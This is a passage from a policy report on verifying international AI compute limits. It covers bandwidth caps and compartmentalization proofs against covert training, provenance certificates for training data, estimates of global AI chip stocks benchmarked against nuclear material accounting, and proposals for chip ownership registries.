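At this rate, a 1 TB model could leave the cluster in under three days. This assumes the worst case, where the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheater controls every answer. Faking hardware failures to send a coded message would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

Forty megabits per second is too much for a system meant to stop secrets from leaving. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that for re-running outputs to slow training substantially on its own, it would have to bring the hidden capacity below 0.01%, fifty times lower. Its author knew of no prototype that had achieved this. The gap may close, since the mismatches come from software that developers can change. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released code for one of its leading models that gives exactly repeatable results, supposedly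 with little loss of speed. Their own device exists only as a design and a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second.

These estimates all concern outgoing traffic, because the designs aim to stop a cluster from doing secret work and sending out the results. The run-level claim depends on incoming traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues give no upper bound on messages hidden there because user prompts and images are too varied.

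A hidden weight update has no effect until the training code applies it, and the step that applies it no longer follows from the declared data and code. A verifier that re-runs the step can detect the mismatch. The taps record what came in, the transcript accounts for how the run used it, and each makes it harder to falsify the other. A training cluster can also load most of its data before the run and then close the link, unlike a public chatbot, which has to accept whatever people type. The link must stay open, however, for reinforcement learning in which the model browses the web or calls outside services.

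Sampling is enough for most of this because a government that signs a treaty and cheats wants to stay hidden. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a complete system based on sampling, with re-runs on computers that each side supplies and then cross-checks. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. A cheat has to escape every check because the verifier only needs to catch one violation.

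False alarms could undermine this check. A hash can fail to match because of a software bug or a cosmic ray, so a cheater can blame a malfunction. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will collapse. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure the usual error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

### What a bandwidth limit can stop

Capping the speed of a link is much simpler than analyzing what goes over it. As Rinberg and colleagues explain, Anthropic already limits uploads from its systems to make its models harder to steal. This approach relies on model weights being much larger than text.

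The same difference in size helps against outside weight updates. Suppose a cluster can receive 10 MB per second. An update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. In a 90-day run, outside chips could send 78 such updates, far too few for ordinary training. Low-communication training weakens the limit. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update would take about 46 minutes, and 2,800 would fit into the 90 days, though nobody has shown that this works well for a model of that size.

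Lucid Computing proposes limits like this for data centers that are only supposed to run finished models. It would divide each data center into groups of machines called pods, such as a rack of 72 GPUs, and cap each pod at 125 MB per second in each direction. It estimates that a busy pod handling text needs no more than 5 or 6 MB per second coming in and 1 or 2 going out, while heavy use of images could raise incoming traffic to 60. A router would send each request to a random pod, so pods could not easily pass work to one another.

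Lucid estimates that under these limits, secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much GPU time, and most of its estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 times. An AI research tool produced the analysis, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to break it. The increase is also inversely proportional to the cap, so a limit ten times looser would cut the 350-fold increase to 35-fold. The design offers weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest, which include most of the models that a treaty with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would ban.

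In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) look for a property that separates running a model from training one. They call a workload compartmentalized if it breaks up into many separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation. Answering questions naturally has this property because each answer depends on a fixed model and a prompt, and even a million-token prompt is only about 2 MB at two bytes per token. Training lacks it because every step needs the results of the steps before. To hand a half-finished trillion-parameter run from one piece to the next, a cheat would have to pass on more than 10 TB, over five million times the size of that prompt.

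Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass their checks while taking part in a frontier training run, even if it used training methods designed to evade detection. The checks would not require the data center to reveal its models or its customers' data. If the argument is right, a developer could use such checks on its other data centers to show that those centers were not calculating updates for the attested run.

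Those data centers could still be generating training data for the attested run. Generating text is what a compartmentalized workload does, so a data center could pass every check and produce a trillion tokens for the run. A bandwidth limit doesn't help much either, because a trillion tokens is about 4 TB, which can be transferred in less than five days at 10 MB per second.

### Data with a computing history of its own

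The computing behind machine-written data can be substantial. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, it uses

2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

which is twice the limit on post-training in the MIRI treaty draft, before counting what it took to train the model that did the writing. If that model wrote 100 drafts of everything and kept only the best, the total would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same 4 TB of text. So a verifier cannot work out how much computing lies behind a dataset from its size. The developer may not know either, if it bought the data from another company.

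One partial answer is to give training data an attested history. When attested chips generate text, they could sign a certificate that includes a hash of the text, a hash of the model that generated it and the amount of computing used. That model would need its own attested chain back to random weights. The record of the new run would include the certificates for its data, and a verifier could add the computing behind the data to the run's total.

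Published designs cover parts of this tracing. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how proofs for separate stages, including training and fine-tuning, could be combined. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* presents a way for a developer to prove that a run followed rules about which data was eligible and how much of each kind it used. Such a rule could cap the share of data without a certificate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that sit alongside AI chips and keep receipts for earlier work. The devices could block an operation that builds on earlier results if it would push the total past a limit.

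The recorded history of training data has to stop somewhere. Text written by people needs no certificate, so a dishonest developer can present machine-written text as human. Much of the recent web is an unlabeled mixture of the two. If a verifier required certificates for everything, developers could not use the web at all, but if it allows exceptions, the uncertified data could be the product of any amount of outside computing. Certificates would still be useful for data that a developer or its suppliers openly generate. They would also force a cheat to lie about where specific files came from, and a former employee or a supplier's records could expose the lie.

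Scores for reinforcement learning raise the same problem with far fewer bytes. Ten million four-byte scores total 40 MB and would arrive in four seconds at 10 MB per second, however large the model that produced them. The simplest defense is to run the scoring model on attested chips and include it in the record. If a developer has to use an outside service, that service would need to prove which model it ran. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a verifiable scoring service of this kind.

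No such defense exists for what a developer has learned. An experiment on hidden chips might show that a certain setting makes training twice as efficient. That result fits in a sentence, so an engineer can remember it and bring it into the building without any device. The transcript would include the setting but not how the developer found it. As Scher's figures showed, such experiments can also be small.

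A run-level claim therefore has to define what counts as a contribution. A verifier can at least partly test the claim that no unattested chip supplied weights, updates, training data or scores. If the claim also ruled out knowledge gained from using unattested chips, no developer could honestly make it, since nearly everyone who trains large models learned how on such chips.

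## Estimating how many AI chips exist

To tell whether a company or a government has left chips out of its declaration, a verifier needs a total from another source to compare it with. For the whole world, the comparison is easy to write down:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips accounted for = chips missing

For a single country, the verifier also adds imports and subtracts exports. For a single company, it starts from the number of chips the company bought. The verifier counts a chip as accounted for once the owner has declared it and someone has confirmed the declaration. The number of chips made includes any that smugglers later obtained, because the maker sold those to somebody, so they show up as missing when nobody declares them.

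### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation at every plant that handles uranium or plutonium, and they call the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is what the plant physically holds at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If it finds only 88 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

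Those 2 kg could be due to measurement error, or to uranium left in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. Inspectors therefore expect a nonzero MUF at plants that process powder, liquid or gas, even if everyone is honest. The MUF can also be negative, which theft can't explain. Under IAEA safeguards, operators and governments compare the MUF with the error they expect from their measurements.

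Fuel assemblies are different because inspectors can count them one by one. Their MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate if even one assembly is missing.

Outsiders have no list of every AI chip, so they estimate the number from revenue and prices, or from the materials that went into the chips. These estimates have the same kind of error as weighing nuclear material in powder form. With a full list, it should be possible to count chips one by one, like nuclear fuel assemblies, because each chip has its own identity and can't get stuck in a pipe the way powder can.

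### How accurate the total has to be

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and puts this at roughly 3% of the world's stock. That implies a stock of

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100-equivalents

A 5% error in a verifier's estimate of the total would be 1.1 million chips, more than all the smuggled chips combined. In 90 days, 1.1 million H100s could do about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above the limit in even the loosest ban that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

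Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 5% of the total, and the verifier wants no more than a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. The verifier has to ignore any shortfall below about 1.8 million chips. If 660,000 chips were missing, it would raise the alarm only about 15% of the time. To catch them 95% of the time, it would need a standard deviation of about 200,000 chips, or 0.9% of the total.

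Most thresholds require much more accuracy than that. The 32,000 H100s that could do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days are about 0.15% of the stock. The stock also roughly doubled in 2025, which doubled the number of chips that a 5% error represents.

### Counting from sales

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. It converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data explains how it counts NVIDIA's chips:

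1. NVIDIA reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter.
2. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, mostly using what NVIDIA tells investors.
3. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

Chip counts estimated from revenue depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's revenue from its Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, is about $126 billion. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Published reports support prices across that range, so the price alone makes the count uncertain by 800,000 chips.

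Google's TPUs are harder to count, because through 2025 Google kept them all and there were no sales to outside customers. Google does pay another company, Broadcom, which handles part of the design and orders the chips from the factory. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 65% of this came from custom AI chips and that Google accounted for around 90% of that, or $12 billion. To get a price per TPU, it adds up the cost of the parts and allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

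price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The margin is probably between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would therefore cost Google between $2,000 and nearly $2,900, so the number of chips that $12 billion could buy varies by more than 40%.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It based this on satellite images and company statements about two large data centers, and on estimates of the share of all Trainium2s in those data centers. A month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI now uses that figure. The table compares three estimates with what the companies disclosed. It uses Epoch AI's conversion rates of about 1.5 Trainium2s to one H100-equivalent and about 2.5 H100-equivalents to one Blackwell GPU.

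| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million (first estimate) | 1.4 million | 730,000 too high |
| NVIDIA Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 300,000 too high |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 1.15 million too low |

Two of these errors are larger than the smuggling estimate. They almost completely cancel out, but a verifier could not have known that they would. The companies' figures also need interpreting. For example, NVIDIA's chief executive gave the Blackwell total as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.

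Epoch AI estimates that the companies it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them during 2025. The 3% figure implies 22 million, and even the gap between that and this round number is three times the quantity a verifier would be looking for. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The worldwide total should be more accurate than its parts because some errors cancel, but a mistake about prices across the whole industry would not cancel.

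Epoch AI's total leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and several startups. Epoch AI thinks these are probably less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, which could still be as much as 2 million H100-equivalents. The total also leaves out gaming GPUs, and it still counts chips that have worn out.

Estimates based on revenue miss chips that a maker has produced but not sold. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same computing power, so the stockpile was equivalent to about 700,000 H100s in computing power. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China.

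### Counting from parts

Another approach is to count what goes into the chips. A factory makes the logic dies, the parts that do the computing, on slices of silicon called wafers. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in stacks that sit next to the logic die. Advanced packaging then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies, and nearly all high-end AI chips use its packaging process, CoWoS.

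Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data estimates the world's supply of each part and how much of it NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used.

| Part | How Epoch AI estimates the supply | Share used by the four companies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC's revenue divided by the price of a wafer, plus an allowance for other factories | About 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity | About 87% |
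| High-bandwidth memory | A supplier's revenue divided by its market share | About 90% |

Logic wafer production is a poor guide to the number of AI chips, because most logic wafers go into phones and other products. Assigning 1% of the world's wafers to the wrong use would change the estimate of AI's share by 10%. The share of dies that work also varies, typically from 50% to 85%, so the same wafers could yield 70% more chips at the high end than at the low end. Epoch AI counts only wafers from the newest processes, so its count misses Cambricon's main AI chip, which uses an older one.

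Packaging and memory are more useful, since most of both goes into AI chips. But TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and analysts' figures for the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. In the first quarter of 2025, the four companies appeared to use 99% of the supply. In many of Epoch AI's simulations they used more than 100%, an impossible result equivalent to a negative MUF.

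In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies accounted for only 64% of the world's memory supply, leaving about $2.65 billion worth unexplained. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that Samsung alone sent Chinese companies about 7 million stacks that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip uses four stacks, so that would be enough for 1.75 million chips, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

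An unexplained remainder can point to a real stockpile of about the size that matters. But Epoch AI already had the reports to explain this one. Without them, the remainder could have meant unused supply, purchases by smaller chip companies or a mistake in the estimates. Epoch AI also starts from the sales data to work out how many parts the four companies used, so its figures are not an independent check on that data.

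### Counting from buyers' spending

Large technology companies publish their capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment. In 2025 this was roughly $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. None of them reports how much of it they spent on AI chips, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. News reports of single purchases can also be confusing. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 NVIDIA chips, but at normal prices they would cost about half that. Private companies and governments may publish nothing.

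Epoch AI therefore uses capital spending mainly as a check. To work out who owns NVIDIA's chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts from NVIDIA's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among those customers using analysts' estimates, then checks whether the result is plausible given each company's capital spending.

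By this method, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

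The large owners would be fairly easy to approach for a declaration, but the others would be harder. Roughly a quarter of the computing power of NVIDIA's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't identify, probably mostly smaller cloud companies. Since NVIDIA's chips make up most of the world's stock, that quarter is at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Estimates for one company can be much better when it publishes more. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, has disclosed its number of GPUs in some years and regularly reports its power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval from 811,000 to 866,000. Even this narrow interval spans 55,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

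Ownership also doesn't show who used the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Google's chips serve its search engine and cloud customers as well as its AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. A developer could leave hundreds of thousands of chips out of its declaration and still be within a range that wide.

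### Why every factory matters

NVIDIA knows how many GPUs it has shipped, and TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed and how many dies passed their tests. Access to their records would remove the guesses about prices, profit margins and product mix that cause most of the error in outside estimates.

AI chips are easier to count when the manufacturer discloses how many chips it sold. Cambricon's annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025, so Epoch AI only had to subtract about 7,200 small chips meant for other devices, leaving roughly 110,000 AI chips. A 50% error in the number of small chips would change the result by only about 3%.

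With full factory records, counting chips could become more like counting nuclear fuel assemblies. The weak point would be the rejects, because a factory could report working dies as defective. If 70 of every 100 dies work but the factory reports only 60, it has hidden one in seven of its good dies. Inspectors would have to test the rejects too, or watch the factory destroy them.

The verifier would also need records from every factory able to make AI chips, but those records might not show whom the chips were for. Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei relied on TSMC logic dies for its Ascend chips and obtained them through intermediaries. An accurate production record at TSMC would have listed those dies under another customer's name. An inspector who checked only the totals would have found nothing missing, and would have needed to look at the design of the dies to learn that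 they were for Huawei's AI chips. TSMC's records also could not show how many of the dies became finished chips, since someone else could package them later.

China also makes its own AI chips, and outside estimates of how many differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. Epoch AI favors the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail. Epoch AI also suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

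If so, a verifier with perfect records from TSMC and none from China would miss all 200,000. Depending on the model, those chips are equivalent to between 70,000 and 150,000 H100s, or two to five times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs over 90 days. A verifier with records only from Chinese logic factories could miss chips that used TSMC's dies. Epoch AI's interval for Huawei's 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, is entirely above the Commerce Department's figure, so it is of little use for estimating Huawei's output if the analysts behind the higher number are wrong.

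Smaller producers also matter. Cambricon's 110,000 chips have the computing power of only about 29,000 H100s, roughly 0.1% of the world's stock, but they could perform nearly 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, makes them. Cambricon has reportedly aimed for 500,000 units in 2026.

### Reconstructing past production

Factory records would be easiest to collect for future chips, but a verifier also has to account for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The IAEA had a comparable problem in South Africa, which produced highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989 but did not agree to let inspectors check all its nuclear material until 1991. The inspectors had to judge whether the country had declared everything it had made.

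The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how they went about it:

1. The inspectors obtained the enrichment plants' operating and accounting records. Many went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years.
2. They calculated a balance for uranium-235, comparing what had gone into each plant with the enriched uranium and the depleted leftovers that had come out. The balance showed an apparent discrepancy.
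3. For the pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, they compared the declared output with other records, including electricity use since 1980 and which parts of the plant had been running. These agreed with one another and with the declaration.
4. They took measurements of the enriched and depleted uranium itself.

The discrepancy may have come from the depleted uranium, which the plant had never measured carefully because it was worth little. The plants had also calculated their own material unaccounted for (MUF) every year, but the inspectors set those figures aside because managers had lacked suitable instruments and had been unwilling to stop production to measure what was inside the equipment.

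After four more visits and many thousands of records, the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it reasonable to conclude that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

Between the two reports, in March 1993, South Africa's president revealed that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The inspectors' first report, which had found no evidence of missing material, was consistent with this because the government had melted down the uranium from the bombs before declaring it. The count was still correct even though nobody had told the inspectors what the uranium had been used for. Similarly, a count of chips can show that a chip exists but not what it has computed.

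An outside estimate was less exact. In *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1993) put South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium at 731 kg, give or take 24 kg, with a further inventory difference large enough for two bombs. The 24 kg margin is only 3%, but it is nearly the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A 3% error in a count of the world's AI chips would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

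In some ways, chips should be easier to count than uranium. Each is a separate item, few companies make them, and a false sales record would have to agree with other companies' records of wafers, packaging and memory. But AI chips have gone to buyers all over the world, whereas South Africa's enriched uranium came from two plants under one state corporation, and the government let inspectors visit every place they asked to see. A chipmaker's sales records may show only the first buyer, which is often a company that builds servers and resells them.

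Even South Africa limited its cooperation, withholding shipping documents to protect the identity of its foreign uranium suppliers. Chip companies could similarly object to sharing records that identify their customers. South Africa's weapons program also kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it received, because it regarded both as ordinary metal. Chip factories may likewise see little reason to keep old test results or counts of scrapped dies, so governments that might later want to reconstruct today's production would have to ask for those records before the factories delete them.

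## Registering who owns each chip

A chipmaker's records can show how many chips it made and who bought them first, but not who has them now. For that, a verifier needs a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and location that stays up to date for as long as the chip exists. Ansari compares this with the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their uranium and plutonium, and thinks a registry is feasible in the near term. Scher and Thiergart think it would take less than a year. Making sure that thousands of owners keep the registry accurate is much harder than setting it up.

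### From factory to scrap

A full registry would record five kinds of event:

1. **Manufacture.** The factory gives each working chip a unique identity and enters it in the registry.
2. **First sale.** The chipmaker records the buyer.
3. **Transfer.** Whenever the chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer both report it, perhaps within a week. If only the seller had to report, it could record a sale and keep the chip.
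4. **Confirmation.** At regular intervals, the owner confirms that it still has the chip.
5. **Destruction.** The owner proves that the chip no longer works, for instance by handing over the remains.

Most chipmakers already give their chips serial numbers, but one printed on a sticker is easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for real ones that had already left (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

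The private key that NVIDIA burns into each chip for attestation would make a better identifier. At each confirmation, the registry's staff could send a random number for the chip to sign, which a sticker cannot do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) mentions another option, the physically unclonable function, which uses tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint. The paper treats how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip as an open question. A valid signature also doesn't show where the chip is, since someone could relay the request to a chip in another country.

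Some chips are never sold, such as the TPUs that Google kept for itself. A registry that began with the first sale would miss those TPUs, which provide nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so the first entry has to come from the factory.

An obvious way to cheat is to report chips as destroyed and keep them. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s reports scrapping 5,000 a year but keeps 500 of those. The 500 chips could do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the limit for training runs in the MIRI treaty draft. Shavit proposes that inspectors investigate any owner who reports losing or destroying a large number of chips, but an owner could avoid this by reporting a few at a time.

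### Where the record can break

NVIDIA might sell an H100 to a server maker such as Dell, which puts it in a server with seven others and sells the server to a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald explain that there are only a few major distributors and that they rarely sell to end customers. Distributors usually work with resellers, a much larger group of small firms around the world. A reseller then sells the server to a cloud company, which rents it out for a few years before selling it on.

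| Step | What the registry should contain | How the record can break |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA to server maker | The new owner of each chip | The invoice lists a batch, and nobody records the individual chips |
| Server maker to distributor | The eight chips in each server | A technician replaces a faulty chip and nobody updates the entry |
| Distributor to reseller | The reseller and its real owners | The reseller is a shell company for someone else |
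| Reseller to cloud company | Reports from both sides | The two sides collude, and the chips go elsewhere |
| Cloud company to its customers | The cloud company, still the owner | The entry does not show who is using the chip |
| Cloud company to second-hand buyer | The buyer and the new location | The buyer is in a country with no registry |
| Last owner to scrapyard | Proof of destruction | The owner sells the chip and reports it as scrap |

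Requiring two reports does not expose the fourth break, because both parties are lying. Discovering the lie would require visiting the cloud company or querying the chips.

A registry would still improve on the current situation, because someone would always be responsible for a missing chip. Shavit proposes that if an unfinished chip disappears in the supply chain, the most recent holder is responsible. US law is more lenient on finished chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert them. They can't deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if they see warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable too, but tracing the chips through their records may be impractical without help from their governments.

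With a list of every chip, a verifier could also check a random sample. Suppose someone has hidden 32,000 of 22 million chips, about 0.15%, which is far too few to show up in an estimate of the world total. If the verifier picks about 1,600 chips at random from the list and asks to see them, it has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the hidden ones, by the same formula that applies to re-running random segments of a training run.

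Honest mistakes make this harder. If owners have accidentally lost or misrecorded 0.1% of their chips, a sample of 1,600 would usually include one or two of those anyway. The verifier would need to check about 10,000 chips instead, and could expect to find about 10 missing if everyone is honest and about 25 if someone has hidden the 32,000. An international inspectorate could realistically make that many visits, especially if many of the chips are in the same buildings.

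### Who would run it

The main proposals call for a record of who owns each chip, but they differ on who should control it. In 2023, Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners, run by a group of governments on behalf of everyone who needs to check a claim. Sastry and colleagues describe an international ledger of transfers but don't settle who would run it. An independent international non-profit could also keep the record, which might suit countries that don't trust each other's regulators.

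Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis evaluated a US-only chip registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would run it.

| Design | Who runs it | Which chips it covers | Who can read it | What happens to those who do not report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | AI training chips, except the few that individuals buy | Verifiers | The last holder answers for missing chips, and large losses lead to an investigation |
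| Sastry and colleagues | Undecided | New cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | Policymakers, within limits still to settle | Audits assign liability for diverted chips |
| Independent non-profit | An international body outside government | Chips that could matter for training a high-risk model | Everyone, by default | They lose a deposit, pay fines or lose access to new chips |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips | The US government | Foreign firms risk losing access to American suppliers |

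The proposals also differ on who has to report. Scher and Thiergart put the duty on chip owners and data center operators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts it on chipmakers, factories and their suppliers, and would have inspectors compare the entries with factory logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large users. Reports from chipmakers alone would soon be out of date, while reports from owners alone would leave out anyone who chose not to report. Comparing the two sets of reports could reveal chips that a maker sold but nobody claims to own.

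Penalties only work on people the registry's operator can reach. Convergence Analysis found good precedents for making American companies report transfers, including the rules on arms exports, but none for sales between two foreign companies. The US could try to cover those sales by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods that other countries make with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected US allies to object strongly.

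A deposit would give every honest owner a reason to register. The chipmaker could pay, say, 5% of each chip's price into a fund, which would return the money to the registered owner over five years. On a $30,000 chip, that is $1,500, or $300 a year. Only a few chipmakers would have to agree to this. It would not deter a government, which could hide 1,000 chips worth $30 million and lose only $1.5 million, but the unclaimed deposits would show which chips to look for and which company last had them.

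Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system for a treaty. Inspectors would track every new chip from the factory through packaging to its installation in a monitored data center, and members would normally refuse transfers to places outside the system. Resellers would have a much smaller role, which would remove several of the breaks in the table. This would be a huge change for an industry that now sells through thousands of firms.

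### What governments record now

No country appears to have a full registry, though the United States collects much of the information for one. American exporters have to file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can see these filings, but the public can't. When a shipment needs a license, the application also lists the quantity and the end user.

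Avellar and Grunewald point out that such records total what has been shipped to a customer over time and don't show what the customer has now. US rules generally don't require companies to keep an inventory of their chips. The exception is data centers with the special status of Data Center Validated End User, which must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. These logs are probably the nearest thing to a working registry, but they cover only those data centers.

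Some records also come from chip factories. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of US rules, some chip designers must give information to the factories that make their chips, and the factories pass it on to BIS every quarter.

The newest source of information is a remote access rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been legally renting advanced chips in other countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered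 in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold comes to

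12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

In 90 days, 750 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule adds together the chips in data centers that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading chips across linked sites. It also applies if a data center takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already had them must obtain a license within 90 days to continue.

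BIS should learn from these applications who is using the chips, which an ownership registry would not show. But the rule leaves out customers below the threshold and those with headquarters in most other countries. The rule requires data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but a Chinese company that rents through a front company would also be missing unless the data center discovers the connection.

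The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the US don't need a license if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS will therefore have some record of most legal sales to these five countries from now on. In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a much broader draft, which would have required permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. That would have been far more useful to a verifier, but it would not have covered chips that stay in the US.

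An importing country may know little about who is buying its chips, as in Malaysia. In July 2025, Malaysia announced that it would require permits for trade in high-end American AI chips. US Senator Tom Cotton (2025) cited this step in a letter asking the Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the real owners of its new data center companies. On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the country still could not enforce the US rules because "we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked Washington for the buyers' names, which would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry that is still only planned (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

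### Crossing borders

National registries would be quicker to set up than an international one, since each government can already order its own companies to report, but they can lose track of chips sold abroad. For example, an American registry can record that a chip went to a buyer in Malaysia, but if Malaysia has no registry, the buyer can resell the chip to anyone and the American entry will never change. If both countries have registries that use the same chip identities and share their entries, they can match each export with an import and investigate any that don't match.

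A single international registry would remove this problem, but rivals would have to reveal their chip holdings to each other, which governments may consider a military secret. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator that collects sensitive reports about AI development would be a "uniquely attractive target" for spies, and that employees who move between the regulator and a company could carry secrets. A list of where every AI chip is would have the same risks, and could also help someone choose targets for sabotage.

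A compromise is for each country to keep its own registry and let others check it without reading it. The hashes that developers could use to commit to training data would also work for chips. For every chip, the country would publish

c = H(serial number ∘ owner ∘ location ∘ r)

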